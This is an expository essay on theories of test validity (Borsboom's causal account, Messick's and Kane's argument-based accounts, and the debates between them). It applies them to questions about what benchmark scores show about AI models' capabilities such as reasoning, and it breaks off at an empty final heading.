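In 1983 the American psychologist Susan Embretson divided construct validity into two parts. Construct representation concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to answer the items. Nomothetic span concerns how the scores correlate with other measures. Most of the evidence that Cronbach and Meehl discuss, such as the correlations of test X with tenseness and sweating, is about nomothetic span.

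Researchers study construct representation by predicting which items will be hard. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 follows one rule. The series 2, 10, 4, 9, 6, 8 interleaves two, one rising by twos and the other falling by ones. If people solve such items by finding rules and holding them in memory, the interleaved series should take longer and produce more mistakes. A researcher can test this without correlating the scores with anything outside the test. But the result would not show the test's span, such as whether people who do well on number series also do well in school. Researchers can understand how people solve a test's items even when the test has little span, or the reverse.

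In Embretson's terms, Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to concentrate on construct representation. This works best for narrow abilities. In some tests of working memory, people recall strings of digits while counting backwards from 100. A longer string puts more load on the same limited capacity, so differences in this capacity plausibly cause differences in scores. It is much harder to describe a process that leads from general intelligence to a correct answer to "Who wrote the *Iliad*?"

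### Differences between people

Borsboom argues that the definition requires only that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their IQ scores. He thinks this is a much weaker claim than that John's intelligence causes John's score, which he denies the definition implies. In his view, intelligence is a dimension on which people differ, and no process inside John need correspond to it. He says people argue at birthday parties about whether intelligence exists, but hardly anyone disputes that differences in intelligence exist.

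This reply answers one objection to the definition but fits poorly with the advice to study how the attribute produces the scores. Test responses come from processes in individual people, and one pupil may solve a puzzle by picturing it while another talks it through. If nothing inside either pupil corresponds to intelligence, researchers still have to explain what the difference between them consists of and how it causes the difference in their scores.

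Other familiar scores do not meet the definition. Researchers often calculate socio-economic status from salary, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise increases a person's status, but the status does not cause the salary. Borsboom calls such a score an index rather than a measurement, and regards the choice of components as a matter of convention and usefulness. By this standard, a language model's average over a dozen benchmarks is also an index, unless a single attribute causes the results.

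### Abilities that reinforce one another

Now suppose that no verbal ability causes pupils' answers to the word question and the passage question. Instead, pupils who know more words understand more of what they read, and pupils who understand what they read pick up more words. Among the pupils who get the word question right, 47% also get the passage question right, compared with 30% of the others. Without a common cause, these figures give the same overall results as the table, with 60% of pupils getting the first question right, 40% the second, and 28% both.

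Network psychometrics models constructs as sets of variables that influence one another or otherwise cannot vary independently. Tiredness and poor sleep, for example, can make each other worse without an underlying illness that causes both. These networks connect symptoms or skills directly, whereas Cronbach and Meehl's networks consist of scientific laws. A network in which every item is connected to every other item with equal strength is statistically equivalent to the Rasch model. A good fit to the Rasch model therefore does not prove that a single attribute causes the answers.

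An experiment could tell the two explanations apart. If a school taught some pupils only new words, the network model would predict that their reading would improve too. The common-cause model would predict better answers only to the word question, unless the teaching also raised verbal ability.

Borsboom became one of the main developers of network psychometrics. He had tried for years to explain how broad attributes such as general intelligence and neuroticism could cause the answers to test questions, and he eventually conceded that, apart from a few isolated successes, he had failed. The causal definition can still apply to single items in a network. For example, a question about sleep validly measures insomnia if insomnia affects how people answer it. But in the network view, "depression" names the whole network of symptoms, so a depression questionnaire is valid if its questions cover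 the right symptoms. This is close to content validity, which many theorists had considered outdated.

His concession is the strongest evidence against applying the 2004 definition to broad abilities. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a single attribute called reasoning causes the scores on a reasoning test. It does not prove that broad abilities have no causal role, since someone else may find the theory he could not.

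### How strong the cause must be

The definition also doesn't say how much of the variation in scores the attribute has to cause. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, considers two extreme readings. On the strict reading, every variation in the attribute causes a variation in the scores and nothing else affects them, so hardly any test would be valid. An intelligence test has a finite number of questions, so it misses small differences in ability, and motivation and mood also affect the scores. A medical test that misses even one in a hundred cases of a disease would be invalid too.

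The lenient reading requires only that some variations in the attribute cause some variations in the scores, which would make too many tests valid. Suppose that more intelligent people earn slightly more because of their intelligence, and that people who earn more take more holidays. A survey of holiday travel would then be a valid intelligence test. An intelligence test would also be a valid measure of air pollution on the day of the test, because pollution affects scores.

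Borsboom and colleagues could reply that the holiday survey is valid but very poor, since they treat validity and quality as separate questions. Larroulet Philippi sees little use in a concept of validity that such a survey satisfies, because people call a test valid to say that others may rely on it. He argues that requiring a fixed minimum of causal influence would not solve the problem, because researchers need different things from a test. His example is the Hamilton scale for depression, which has seventeen questions, some of them about sleep. It may be good enough to show that depression is more common in one region than in another. But it could make a sleeping pill look like an antidepressant, because people who sleep better get better scores even if they are just as depressed.

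The example shows that a test can be unfit for some uses even when the attribute causes the scores. The causal definition is better understood as a minimum requirement. If depression had no effect on the answers, the scale would be useless for both purposes, unless the answers correlated with depression by chance or because a third factor affected both.

### Valid measures and legitimate constructs

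A test can also go wrong because the attribute itself is badly conceived. Stone (2019), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, blames much of the confusion about construct validity on a failure to separate it from construct legitimacy. Construct validity is a feature of a measure in relation to a construct, whereas construct legitimacy is a feature of the construct itself and depends on whether the construct is useful in the theory it belongs to.

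In the attention deficit research, the adults' ratings did not distinguish how well children listened from how organised they were. That casts doubt on whether listening is a separate trait, and more accurate ratings would not remove the doubt. By contrast, a spelling test that rewards neat handwriting measures a sound construct badly.

Borsboom's requirement that the attribute exist resembles legitimacy but is stricter, since a construct might belong in a theory without referring to anything that causes behaviour. As Larroulet Philippi notes, Stone also ties validity to evidence, defining a measure as valid only if people have sufficient reason to believe that it tracks the construct. Borsboom would call that a definition of successful validation. Stone's distinction between legitimacy and validity is useful under either definition, because it helps researchers decide whether to repair the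 test or reconsider what they are trying to measure.

### Do language models have such attributes?

Freiesleben thinks Borsboom's first condition may be defensible for people, whose reasoning plausibly depends on mechanisms in the brain, but is hard to defend for language models. A model may behave in ways that people associate with reasoning, but it is unclear what it would mean for the model also to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Inferring such an attribute from behaviour requires particularly strong evidence.

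Correlations between benchmarks would not provide that evidence. Larger models with more training data may get better at many tasks at once, even if the tasks have nothing else in common. The common cause would then be the training, and it need not correspond to any single attribute inside the models.

Defenders of the causal account can appeal to interpretability, the study of how models work internally. If researchers found a component that produced a model's reasoning, they would have evidence for both of Borsboom's conditions. But Freiesleben observes that most results so far concern narrow matters, such as facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition. He wants to see reliable links between internal structures and a complex capability.

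*Stop Before You Fail* (2025) reports a broader signal. The researchers examined the hidden states (the numbers inside the network) at the last piece of the input, before the model began its answer, and could partly predict from them which questions it would solve. They warn that the signal may partly reflect how difficult the question is. Simple indicators of difficulty taken from the text also helped predict success, but much less. However, a state that predicts success need not cause it, and the result does not show that the state has to do with reasoning in particular.

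Intervention would be better evidence, and it is easier with language models than with people because researchers can copy a model, alter one component in the copy, and give both versions the same test. Any consistent difference in their scores must come from that change. To count as evidence for reasoning, the change would have to affect many kinds of reasoning task while leaving other abilities, such as recalling facts, mostly intact. If it affected everything, the component might only help the model read the question. Such an experiment would test Borsboom's second condition more directly than any correlation between different people's scores, although it could also show that "reasoning" is several separate mechanisms.

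A defender of the causal account might say that a capability is just the corresponding behaviour. Freiesleben answers that behaviours do not usually cause one another. A model's performance on theory of mind tasks may correlate with its performance on reasoning tasks without being caused by it, so this version closely resembles the nomological account. One could also conclude that benchmarks measure no capabilities at all, but he considers that too restrictive, since talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

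He defends correlations in a similar way. If causal structures lie behind the scores, they should produce systematic correlations, so agreement between network and data is at least necessary. But as with Borsboom's rods, if all the models in a sample reason about equally well, their scores may show none of the expected correlations even though the tests are valid. If there are no such structures, he argues, agreement still gives some reason to use psychological words for models. This is reasonable as long as nobody takes the words to describe a mechanism.

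### Trying and succeeding

Philosophers have also asked what it takes to have a capability without assuming an inner attribute behind it. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. In their sense, a model "tries" to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding, so they do not assume that models have intentions.

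They test this by changing the question. A model that adds 23 and 34 to get 57 should change its answer if 23 becomes 24, and keep it if the question asks for "the sum of" the two numbers. If a user has told the model to output 57 whatever the question is, it will still answer 57 when 23 becomes 24, so its first answer, though correct, was not evidence that it can add.

An evaluator who follows their procedure generates many questions, puts them to the model under several conditions, such as different prompts, and discards the outputs that were not attempts at the task. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under some set of conditions. This allows for a capable model that fails because of an unsuitable prompt. It also excludes accidental success, as when GPT-4 did well on a set of questions about cause and effect that it had largely memorised.

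Accounts based on success rates alone do not exclude such cases. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls a task feasible for a model if the model's probability of success exceeds a threshold, and practically impossible if 128 attempts all fail, which puts the true success rate below about 3/128, or 2.3%, with 95% confidence. These statistical criteria are clear, but a model that had memorised the answer would meet them as easily as one that had worked it out.

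Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their behavioural test cannot separate two capabilities that would lead to the same outputs in all conditions. They also acknowledge that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so evaluators cannot check whether the model ignores irrelevant changes. In such cases, evaluators may have to look inside the model.

Harding and Sharadin's procedure also requires success under only *some* conditions, so a model may succeed partly because the prompt explains the method step by step. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) deals with this problem by defining capability relative to a work budget and an input limit, and by counting input that reduces the work as assistance. Evaluators who use Harding and Sharadin's procedure need a similar rule about how much help a prompt may give.

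Harding and Sharadin's account is more practical than Borsboom's for a well-defined task like addition, because evaluators can decide which outputs to count without first proving that an inner attribute exists. It is less helpful for reasoning in general, because evaluators must first choose the tasks and a standard of success. They illustrate this with a man called Kevin, who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries but is tested only on vases from the Yuan dynasty. His results are evidence of his ability with Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough, and anyone who uses the results this way has to argue that they are.

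## Validity as the support for conclusions drawn from scores

People nearly always want to conclude more from a score than the test has shown directly. Messick and Kane therefore evaluate the conclusion and the reasons for it, not the test alone.

Messick defines validity as an "overall evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations people give to scores and the actions they base on them. The same algebra test may support the conclusion that a student can solve quadratic equations but not the conclusion that she would make a good engineer. For Messick, validity comes in degrees and can change when new evidence appears or a new group takes the test. Borsboom's account differs in that a test could be valid before anyone had studied it, when Messick would not yet have grounds for judging its validity.

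Messick kept the idea of a construct and much of Cronbach and Meehl's approach. He distinguished six aspects of construct validity, which work as a checklist for any test.

| Aspect | Question | Example for an algebra test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover all the important parts of the construct? | Lecturers compare the questions with the algebra that students need |
| Substantive | Do test takers use the mental processes that the theory describes? | Students think aloud while they solve the problems |
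| Structural | Does the scoring rule fit the way the parts of the construct combine? | Researchers check whether strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another |
| Generalizability | Does the score mean the same across tasks, occasions, markers and groups? | Students take a second version a week later |
| External | Do scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts? | Scores correlate with marks in algebra more than with reading scores |
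| Consequential | What results from interpreting and using the scores, and does any harm come from a fault in the test? | The college follows the progress of students with low scores |

A test can satisfy either the content or the substantive aspect without satisfying the other. For example, a question may look like a test of problem solving although most students answer it from memory. Testing time spent on one aspect can also leave less for the other. One long problem reveals a lot about how a student handles that problem but leaves little time for others, so it is a weaker basis for conclusions about algebra in general.

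Messick does not require every kind of evidence. For example, a tester who has too few test-takers to study how well a test predicts success can rely more on other evidence, but has to defend the omission. His checklist is less useful for deciding which evidence to collect first.

### From a student's answers to a decision

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complains that the American test standards of the time recommended many sources of evidence without explaining how to choose among them. That encouraged testers to collect whatever was easiest. He asks them to write out the reasoning that leads from the scores to the conclusion, and then to look for evidence on its most doubtful assumptions. He first called this reasoning the interpretive argument and later, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013), the interpretation/use argument.

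His example is a college that uses an algebra test to place new students in either calculus or remedial algebra. Suppose the test has 20 questions, the cut-off is 12, and a student gets 13 right. The college's reasoning for placing her in calculus has five steps.

**Scoring** leads from her answers to the number 13. This step assumes that the answer key is correct and that the marker followed it.

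**Generalization** extends her result on these 20 questions on this day to similar questions on other days. It assumes that the sample of questions is representative and large enough. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool, her result of 65% has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. Her success rate over the whole pool could plausibly lie between 44% and 86%, so it could be below the 60% cut-off. The college would need 80 questions to halve the standard error.

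**Extrapolation** extends the conclusion from test questions to the algebra she will meet in calculus. The test may consist of short multiple-choice questions, while calculus homework takes pages of working. Kane suggests analysing which algebraic skills the calculus course uses. The college could then list those skills, instead of assuming only that students need "algebra", and check that the test covers them.

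**Theory-based interpretation** leads from performance to an explanation of it. Even this simple test involves some theory, because the college assumes that students solve calculus problems by using algebra. More ambitious explanations need more theory. Kane points out that people could interpret the same reading test scores as skill at answering questions about passages, as reading comprehension, as verbal aptitude or as intelligence. He also imagines measuring authoritarianism by how much managers like the colour green, which would be plausible only if a well-supported theory linked the two. He accepts that any claim about a theoretical construct depends on a theory in this way.

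**Decision** is the step from the interpretation to the placement, and it depends on values as well as facts. The college must believe that failing calculus is bad enough to justify a second course, and that redesigning the calculus course to suit everyone would not be better. It must also believe that the algebra course helps students with low scores but would do little for those with high scores. The table shows invented calculus pass rates for three colleges.

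| | Low scorers, straight to calculus | Low scorers, algebra first | High scorers, straight to calculus | High scorers, algebra first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College A | 40% | 65% | 80% | 81% |
| College B | 40% | 41% | 80% | 81% |
| College C | 40% | 65% | 80% | 95% |

At all three colleges, high scorers who go straight to calculus pass twice as often as low scorers who do the same, so the test predicts success equally well. Only College A has good reason to use the test to place students. At College B, the algebra course hardly helps anyone. At College C, it helps both groups, so the college might do better to teach algebra to everyone. A correlation between test scores and calculus results would not show these differences in how much the algebra course helps.

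### Weak steps

Kane writes that the argument is "no stronger than its weakest links", and he would test the doubtful assumptions first. He does not assign probabilities to them, but an example shows why this order makes sense. Suppose a conclusion requires four independent assumptions, three of them 95% likely to be true and the other 50%. The chance that all four are true is 43%. Evidence that raised one of the likely assumptions to 99% would increase that chance to only 45%, while evidence that raised the doubtful one to 80% would increase it to 69%.

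A weak step undermines the conclusions that depend on it but not the earlier ones. If the calculus lecturer teaches the necessary algebra in class, the test may be useless for placement and still measure algebra well. If the questions are so wordy that poor readers fail them, the conclusion about algebra is unsound, and so is the placement based on it.

Every check relies on its own assumptions. A psychologist who measures reaction times relies on an electronic timer, and therefore on the physics behind it. Kane avoids an endless series of checks by treating such assumptions as background knowledge unless someone has a specific reason to doubt them. Scientists usually proceed this way, but it means validation depends partly on what people happen to doubt.

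Messick also points out that a tester may leave an assumption out of the argument. He examined the seven assumptions in a 1992 version of Kane's placement example and found that none dealt with the structural aspect. The student with 13 correct answers might have got every question on fractions wrong, and her total would not show this, because her correct answers on other skills make up for it. A rule that required a minimum score in each skill might place students better. Even a tester who prefers Kane's method can therefore use the six aspects to look for gaps in an argument.

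### Whether consequences belong to validity

Messick counts harmful consequences against validity only if they come from a fault in the test. Suppose few students from immigrant families pass an algebra test. If the wording is too hard for people still learning English, the scores understate how much algebra they know, and the harm counts against validity. If their schools taught them less algebra, the scores may be accurate, and the harm is a matter for social policy.

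Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, thinks this still mixes two questions, what the scores mean and whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. A biology exam may cover the curriculum well, but a school would still have to decide whether to refuse diplomas to students who fail it. And if requiring the exam persuaded more students to stay in school, that would not show that the exam covered the curriculum. Cizek would reserve "validity" for the meaning of the scores and use "justification" for the case for using them, which would also consider costs, alternatives to testing and fairness. He adds that nobody has ever produced the single overall judgement that Messick's definition requires.

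Cizek concedes that a test's consequences occasionally reveal what it measures. In an experiment on how fast people packed golf balls, the participants worked so close to the assembly line that men, who had longer arms on average, did not have room to move quickly. The men's higher failure rate showed that the results depended on arm length as well as packing speed.

Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, replies that testers cannot settle what scores mean without considering their use. To check whether an exam covers the curriculum, they must first know which curriculum it should cover. If a state has just changed its curriculum, an exam that measures schools' progress should follow the new one, while an exam required for a diploma should follow the old one that the students were taught. Shepard also thinks that a single overall judgement can come from a programme of research and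 need not appear in one publication.

She also argues that courts and the public now take "valid" to mean fit for purpose, so a narrower definition would mislead them. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select employees for better jobs. The tests disadvantaged black workers, and the company had no evidence that the scores were related to job performance. The court held that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". A year later, in *Larry P. v. Riles*, a federal court in California halted the use of IQ tests to place black children in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". Shepard notes that such a test might measure intelligence well enough in another context and still not show which children could benefit from ordinary lessons.

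The 2014 edition of the American test standards supports Shepard's position by defining validity in terms of interpretations "for proposed uses of tests". Much of the dispute is about the word "validity", because Cizek and Shepard agree that accurate scores are not enough to justify a use. Cizek is right that good evidence about accuracy cannot make up for poor evidence about the use, or vice versa. Kane's argument already meets this requirement, because the decision is a separate step with its own assumptions. The danger of Cizek's terminology is that a publisher could sell a test as valid and leave its buyers to work out whether they should use it.

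### Arguments from benchmark scores

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's approach to benchmarks that measure how well machine learning models predict something, such as what a photograph shows. They write the general form of the argument as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions and I for the conclusion. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies".

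A researcher states the intended conclusion, lists conditions under which it would follow, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka break this reasoning into five smaller inferences, and a given conclusion may need only some of them.

| Inference | Leads from | Leads to | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Error on the benchmark's examples | Expected error on new examples of the same kind | The evaluation data are independent of the model; the examples are independent draws from one distribution; there are enough of them |
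| Extrapolation | Expected error on one benchmark | Error on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data; scores on one metric are informative about others |
| Conceptualization | Error across benchmarks | Error on the task in general | The benchmark problem describes the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success at it |
| Predictability | The lowest error of a set of models | The best performance possible on the task | The models are diverse and the dataset is large; the data include the relevant features |
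| Decision | Performance on the task | A rule for action | The rule reflects the value of the outcomes; it is fair to different groups; it has no harmful effects on the wider system |

Generalization is the only one of these inferences that is mainly a matter of statistics. A model f has an average error on the benchmark's n examples of

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. The researcher wants to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over the whole population of such examples. If the conditions in the table are met, the law of large numbers ensures that the measured error is close to the expected error.

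### What ImageNet scores support

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers used it for a competition in which models sorted images into 1,000 classes. The reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many people took this as progress in image classification generally. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine the strong version of that conclusion, that a model's error rate on ImageNet reflects its error rate on image classification tasks in general.

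The generalization step is open to doubt because researchers used the same images for years. They could learn from earlier results which designs did well on those images, so the models were not fully independent of the evaluation data. To measure the effect, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new images in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new images, but their rankings stayed the same.

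The drop was smaller for newer and more accurate models. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the drop should not have shrunk over time. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed it mainly to subtle differences in how they collected the new images. This explanation largely supports the generalization step but weakens extrapolation, because it implies that even a careful copy of a benchmark can produce quite different error rates.

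Researchers also tested 16 ImageNet models on other image classification tasks, and the models ranked in nearly the same order. Models scored much lower on two newer image collections, but their rankings stayed stable. Small distortions of the images can make performance fall sharply.

Conceptualization also has problems. ImageNet gives each photograph one official label, although about 20% of the photographs could reasonably have several. To allow for this, the competition counted a model as correct if the official label was among its five guesses. A model could therefore get full credit for naming the right breed of dog even if it also guessed "pirate" and "shovel", while a model that named two very similar breeds and other objects that really were in the picture could get none.

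Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which models are better, but not about absolute error rates in general. Suppose two models get 80% and 70% of the original images right, and 68% and 57% of the new ones. The first model does not classify 80% of images correctly in general, but it is still the better of the two. The size of its lead is also uncertain, because the gains from one model to the next shrank when experts gave each image all the labels that fitted. A ranking is enough to track progress in the field, but it does not show whether the best model is accurate enough to sort medical scans.

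A ranking of models can be less certain than a conclusion about how well they perform overall. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used survey data on more than 4,200 American families to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. When researchers repeatedly resampled the evaluation data, the top model for grades changed more than half the time. The ranking was therefore unreliable, even though the scores clearly showed that every model predicted poorly.

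The conclusion that the challenge showed such outcomes to be inherently unpredictable fails at the predictability step. The survey recorded 12,942 features, about three for every family, so the models had few families to learn from relative to the number of features. Interviews with 40 of the children and their families also found influences that the survey had missed. One girl, for example, got better grades than predicted because of strong support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only that predictions from the data typically available will very probably be poor.

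Neither argument requires the models to have an internal attribute that causes their scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka do not reject Borsboom's account. They regard it as a view of what validity is, while Kane's account concerns how people can know whether a conclusion is valid. A researcher who doubts that models have such attributes can still check each step from ImageNet scores to a ranking.

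## The objection that inference alone leaves the construct unspecified

People largely agree on what it means to identify what a photograph shows, so a researcher can use ImageNet scores to justify a ranking of models without a theory of image classification. People agree much less about what reasoning is. Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane give researchers little help with such constructs. Both focus on the conclusions people draw from scores and, in his view, neglect what the scores measure.

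### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To validate a test of an abstract construct, a tester has to say what the construct is.
2. On the inferential account, the tester only has to show that there is good support for the conclusions people draw from the scores.
3. There can be good support for those conclusions while it remains open what the test measures.
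4. A tester can therefore satisfy the inferential account without having validated the test as a measure of the construct.

Freiesleben defends the first premise by pointing out that people still dispute what "reasoning" means when applied to language models. He thinks researchers should clarify the meaning before asking what follows from a score. Borsboom and colleagues hold a stronger version of this premise, because they require a theory of how the attribute produces people's answers. Ramminger and Jacobs (2024) explain in *Primacy of theory* that Borsboom and colleagues believe anyone who knew the nature of an attribute would also know how to measure it.

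The second premise matches the view that Borsboom, Cramer and Kievit (2009) describe and reject in *The end of construct validity*. On that view, validity belongs to interpretations of scores and reflects the strength of the evidence for them. The third premise is Freiesleben's main complaint.

He also repeats an older complaint that Messick and Kane made construct validity too broad. He attributes it to Borsboom and to Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who proposed in 2007 that educational testers change their terminology. The college's argument for its algebra test, for example, covers the answer key, the pass rates in calculus and the cost of an extra course. When one argument covers so much, it is hard to say at what point anyone has shown that the test measures algebra.

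Shepard replies that Kane's method deals with the breadth, because testers can use it to identify which claims matter most and should come first. Her reply is reasonable, but it does not answer Freiesleben's main complaint. A tester could follow Cizek's recommendation to leave every consequence of testing out of the argument and still not have said what reasoning is.

### Two explanations of the same scores

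To test the third premise, suppose a school gives its pupils a test of number series such as 3, 6, 12, 24. High scorers also do better on letter series, shape series and newspaper puzzles. One teacher thinks the test measures reasoning. Another thinks it measures familiarity with this kind of puzzle, because some pupils have worked through puzzle books for years. Both teachers expect high scorers to do better on all these tasks.

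The school then sets a new kind of problem. Pupils mark points on the edge of a circle and join every pair of points with a straight line. One point leaves the circle in one piece, two points give two pieces, three give four, four give eight and five give sixteen. Pupils must work out the largest number of pieces that six points can give. The answer is 31, although continuing the doubling pattern would give 32.

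The first teacher predicts that high scorers will do better on this problem, because good reasoners will draw the lines and check the pattern. The second predicts that they will do worse, because practised pupils will write 32 at once while the others will count.

A little probability theory shows why the earlier results could not settle the matter. Let R be the reasoning explanation, F the familiarity explanation and E a new result. Then

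P(R | E) / P(F | E) = [P(E | R) / P(E | F)] × [P(R) / P(F)].

The last fraction gives the odds between the explanations before the result. If both explanations make the result equally likely, the fraction before it is 1 and the odds do not change. If the odds start out even, they would still be even after a hundred tasks of the old kind. Suppose that high scorers do better on the circle problem, and that this result had an 80% chance if the test measures reasoning and a 20% chance if it measures familiarity. The result changes the odds from even to 4 to 1 in favour of reasoning.

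The thought experiment supports the third premise only for some conclusions. The school doesn't need to know what the test measures to conclude, on good evidence, that high scorers will do well on other series puzzles. But it has not yet claimed that the test measures reasoning, so the objection that it leaves reasoning undefined does not apply.

The conclusion that high scorers reason well is different, because it implies a prediction about the circle problem. Before the pupils tried that problem, the evidence did not favour reasoning over familiarity. A tester who followed Kane would have had to admit this, because Kane's approach requires testers to examine plausible alternatives as well as the interpretation they prefer (Hathcoat, 2013, *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*). So the third premise is false of the conclusion that matters to the objection.

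Still, someone had to think of the familiarity explanation and of a problem that would test it. Kane's method requires testers to look for rival explanations but gives no guidance on where to find them, which a theory of the construct can provide.

Hathcoat describes an example from Borsboom and colleagues in which children look at a balance with weights at various distances from the centre and say which side will go down. Psychologists have theories about the strategies children use at different stages of development. Suppose a girl compares only the number of weights. If there are three weights one step from the centre on the left and two weights two steps out on the right, she will say "left". But the right side goes down, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. When the distances are equal, her strategy gives the correct answer.

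A tester with a theory of the possible strategies can choose in advance items on which one strategy succeeds and another fails, whereas the two teachers needed a lucky idea to find such items. Researchers can then check whether children's answers fall into the patterns the theory predicts.

### Phlogiston

Borsboom and colleagues also argue that good evidence for an interpretation is not enough to make it valid. Eighteenth-century chemists had strong evidence that burning objects released phlogiston. One of them might have burned a log, weighed the ash and interpreted the lost weight as the amount of phlogiston in the log. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, this one was valid at the time and became invalid when chemists refuted the theory, even though nothing about the log, the fire or the scales had changed. Borsboom and colleagues call this consequence absurd,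 and on their own definition the measurement was never valid.

Borsboom and Markus (2013) use the same example in *Truth and evidence in validity theory*, a reply to Kane, to argue more generally that truth and evidence are distinct, so an interpretation can have high validity on Kane's account and still be false. They do not treat this as fatal, and suggest several ways his theory could meet the challenge.

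One could answer by comparing validity to a justified verdict. A court may be right to convict an innocent man on the evidence before it, and a later court may be right to release him when a new witness comes forward. Similarly, chemists may have been justified in their interpretation in 1750 but not in 1800. This seems absurd only to people who take "valid" to mean that the test measures the attribute. Many people do, including, according to Borsboom and colleagues, most working researchers and textbook writers. A tester who uses Messick's definition would cause less confusion by calling an interpretation well supported rather than valid.

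The phlogiston example helps Freiesleben less than it may seem to, because the chemists had said clearly what they meant to measure. They held that phlogiston escaped during burning and that air could absorb only a limited amount of it, so a candle under a glass jar went out. Their theory was wrong, but it linked phlogiston to observations by laws, as Cronbach and Meehl require, and many observations agreed with it. Anyone who uses the example against Kane therefore has to explain why it does not count equally against nomological networks.

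### A test that measures nothing

Borsboom and colleagues draw another odd consequence from defining validity as strength of evidence. Suppose a magazine quiz promises to reveal the reader's "inner colour", but its scores change at random from week to week, the answers to different questions are unrelated, and the scores correlate with nothing else. There is then excellent evidence for the interpretation that the quiz measures nothing, so by this definition that interpretation has high construct validity.

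Messick and Kane can accept this result because they call interpretations valid, not tests. They do not have to call the quiz valid. Similarly, an engineer's report can strongly support the statement that a bridge is unsafe without making the bridge safer. The result is absurd only if someone applies "valid" to the quiz itself instead of to the statement about it.

The argument does show that the definition alone does not require a test to measure anything. Testers who claim that a test measures reasoning have to include that claim in the interpretation and accept what it implies. In 2004 Borsboom and colleagues asked how a test could measure people's attitude to nuclear energy if there were no attitudes. The question is fair, but it applies only to testers who say their test measures an attitude.

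Hathcoat uses the example of the Collegiate Learning Assessment, a test of critical thinking and related skills. One tester may believe that critical thinking is a real attribute and that the test detects differences in it. Another may regard "critical thinking" as a useful label for some purposes, or have no opinion on whether it names anything real. A college that only wants to select students for a special programme may not care whether it does. Kane's approach requires no commitment to any of these positions before the evidence is in, and each of these people would have to defend a different claim. Hathcoat points out that a follower of Kane could adopt Borsboom's causal claim as the interpretation to test.

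### The theory that Messick and Kane require

The second premise, that the inferential account requires only that conclusions be supported, is misleading about Messick. His definition of validity mentions theory as well as evidence. For example, what he calls the substantive aspect of validity requires a theory of the mental processes that test takers use.

Messick called his view of constructs constructive realism. He saw constructs as people's imperfect attempts to describe traits that exist whether or not anyone describes them. Some traits may affect behaviour before anyone has a construct for them, and some useful constructs may correspond to nothing real. By this standard, the school's teachers would have to describe what they mean by reasoning, but they could use the description before knowing whether a single trait matched it.

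For Kane, how much theory a tester needs depends on the conclusion the tester wants to draw. He distinguishes observable attributes, such as skill at a certain kind of task, from theoretical constructs. A tester may need little theory for an observable attribute because, as Kane points out, one can find out whether people can do a job without deeply understanding how they do it. But Kane thinks a tester will typically need a nomological network for a theoretical construct, as Freiesleben himself reports. Kane therefore accepts the first premise for the constructs that the objection is about.

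He made a related point in *Terminology, Emphasis, and Utility in Validation* (2008), his answer to Lissitz and Samuelsen. There he discusses operational definitions, which define an attribute by the procedure for measuring it. Such a definition supports conclusions only about how well people perform a kind of task. Test developers may choose this narrow interpretation, but then they should label the test accordingly. The school would need a theory of reasoning if it called its test "reasoning", but not if it called it "number series".

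An accurate label may not stop people from drawing bolder conclusions. A head teacher might assume that the number series scores show who reasons well and use them to choose pupils for the debating team. In Kane's terms, she has made a new argument, which needs its own support. Kane's point is correct, but it helps only if someone asks her to write the argument down.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's version of Kane's method requires theory. In its conceptualization step, the benchmark must capture the essential aspects of the task, and they say researchers have to defend this claim mainly with conceptual or theoretical arguments. Data from other benchmarks, the main evidence for extrapolation, are not enough for this step.

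ImageNet's makers initially drew its 1,000 classes at random from more than 5,000 in a larger database, which follows the structure of WordNet, a widely accepted database of English words. They later added 90 breeds of dog to make the task harder. Anyone can compare the selection with the full list and see that dogs take up a large share of the selection. Nobody has such a list for reasoning. To meet the same condition for a reasoning benchmark, a researcher would first need a theory of what reasoning includes. Freiesleben and Zezulka's method shows where that theory is needed but does not provide it.

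At least one framework combines the accounts directly. Freiesleben cites *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), in which Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues propose a validity-centred way to evaluate AI systems. According to Freiesleben, they build nomological networks into an inferential framework so that researchers can use it for more complex constructs. If that combination is consistent, researchers can accept the inferential account and still specify the construct.

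### Dividing the work between the accounts

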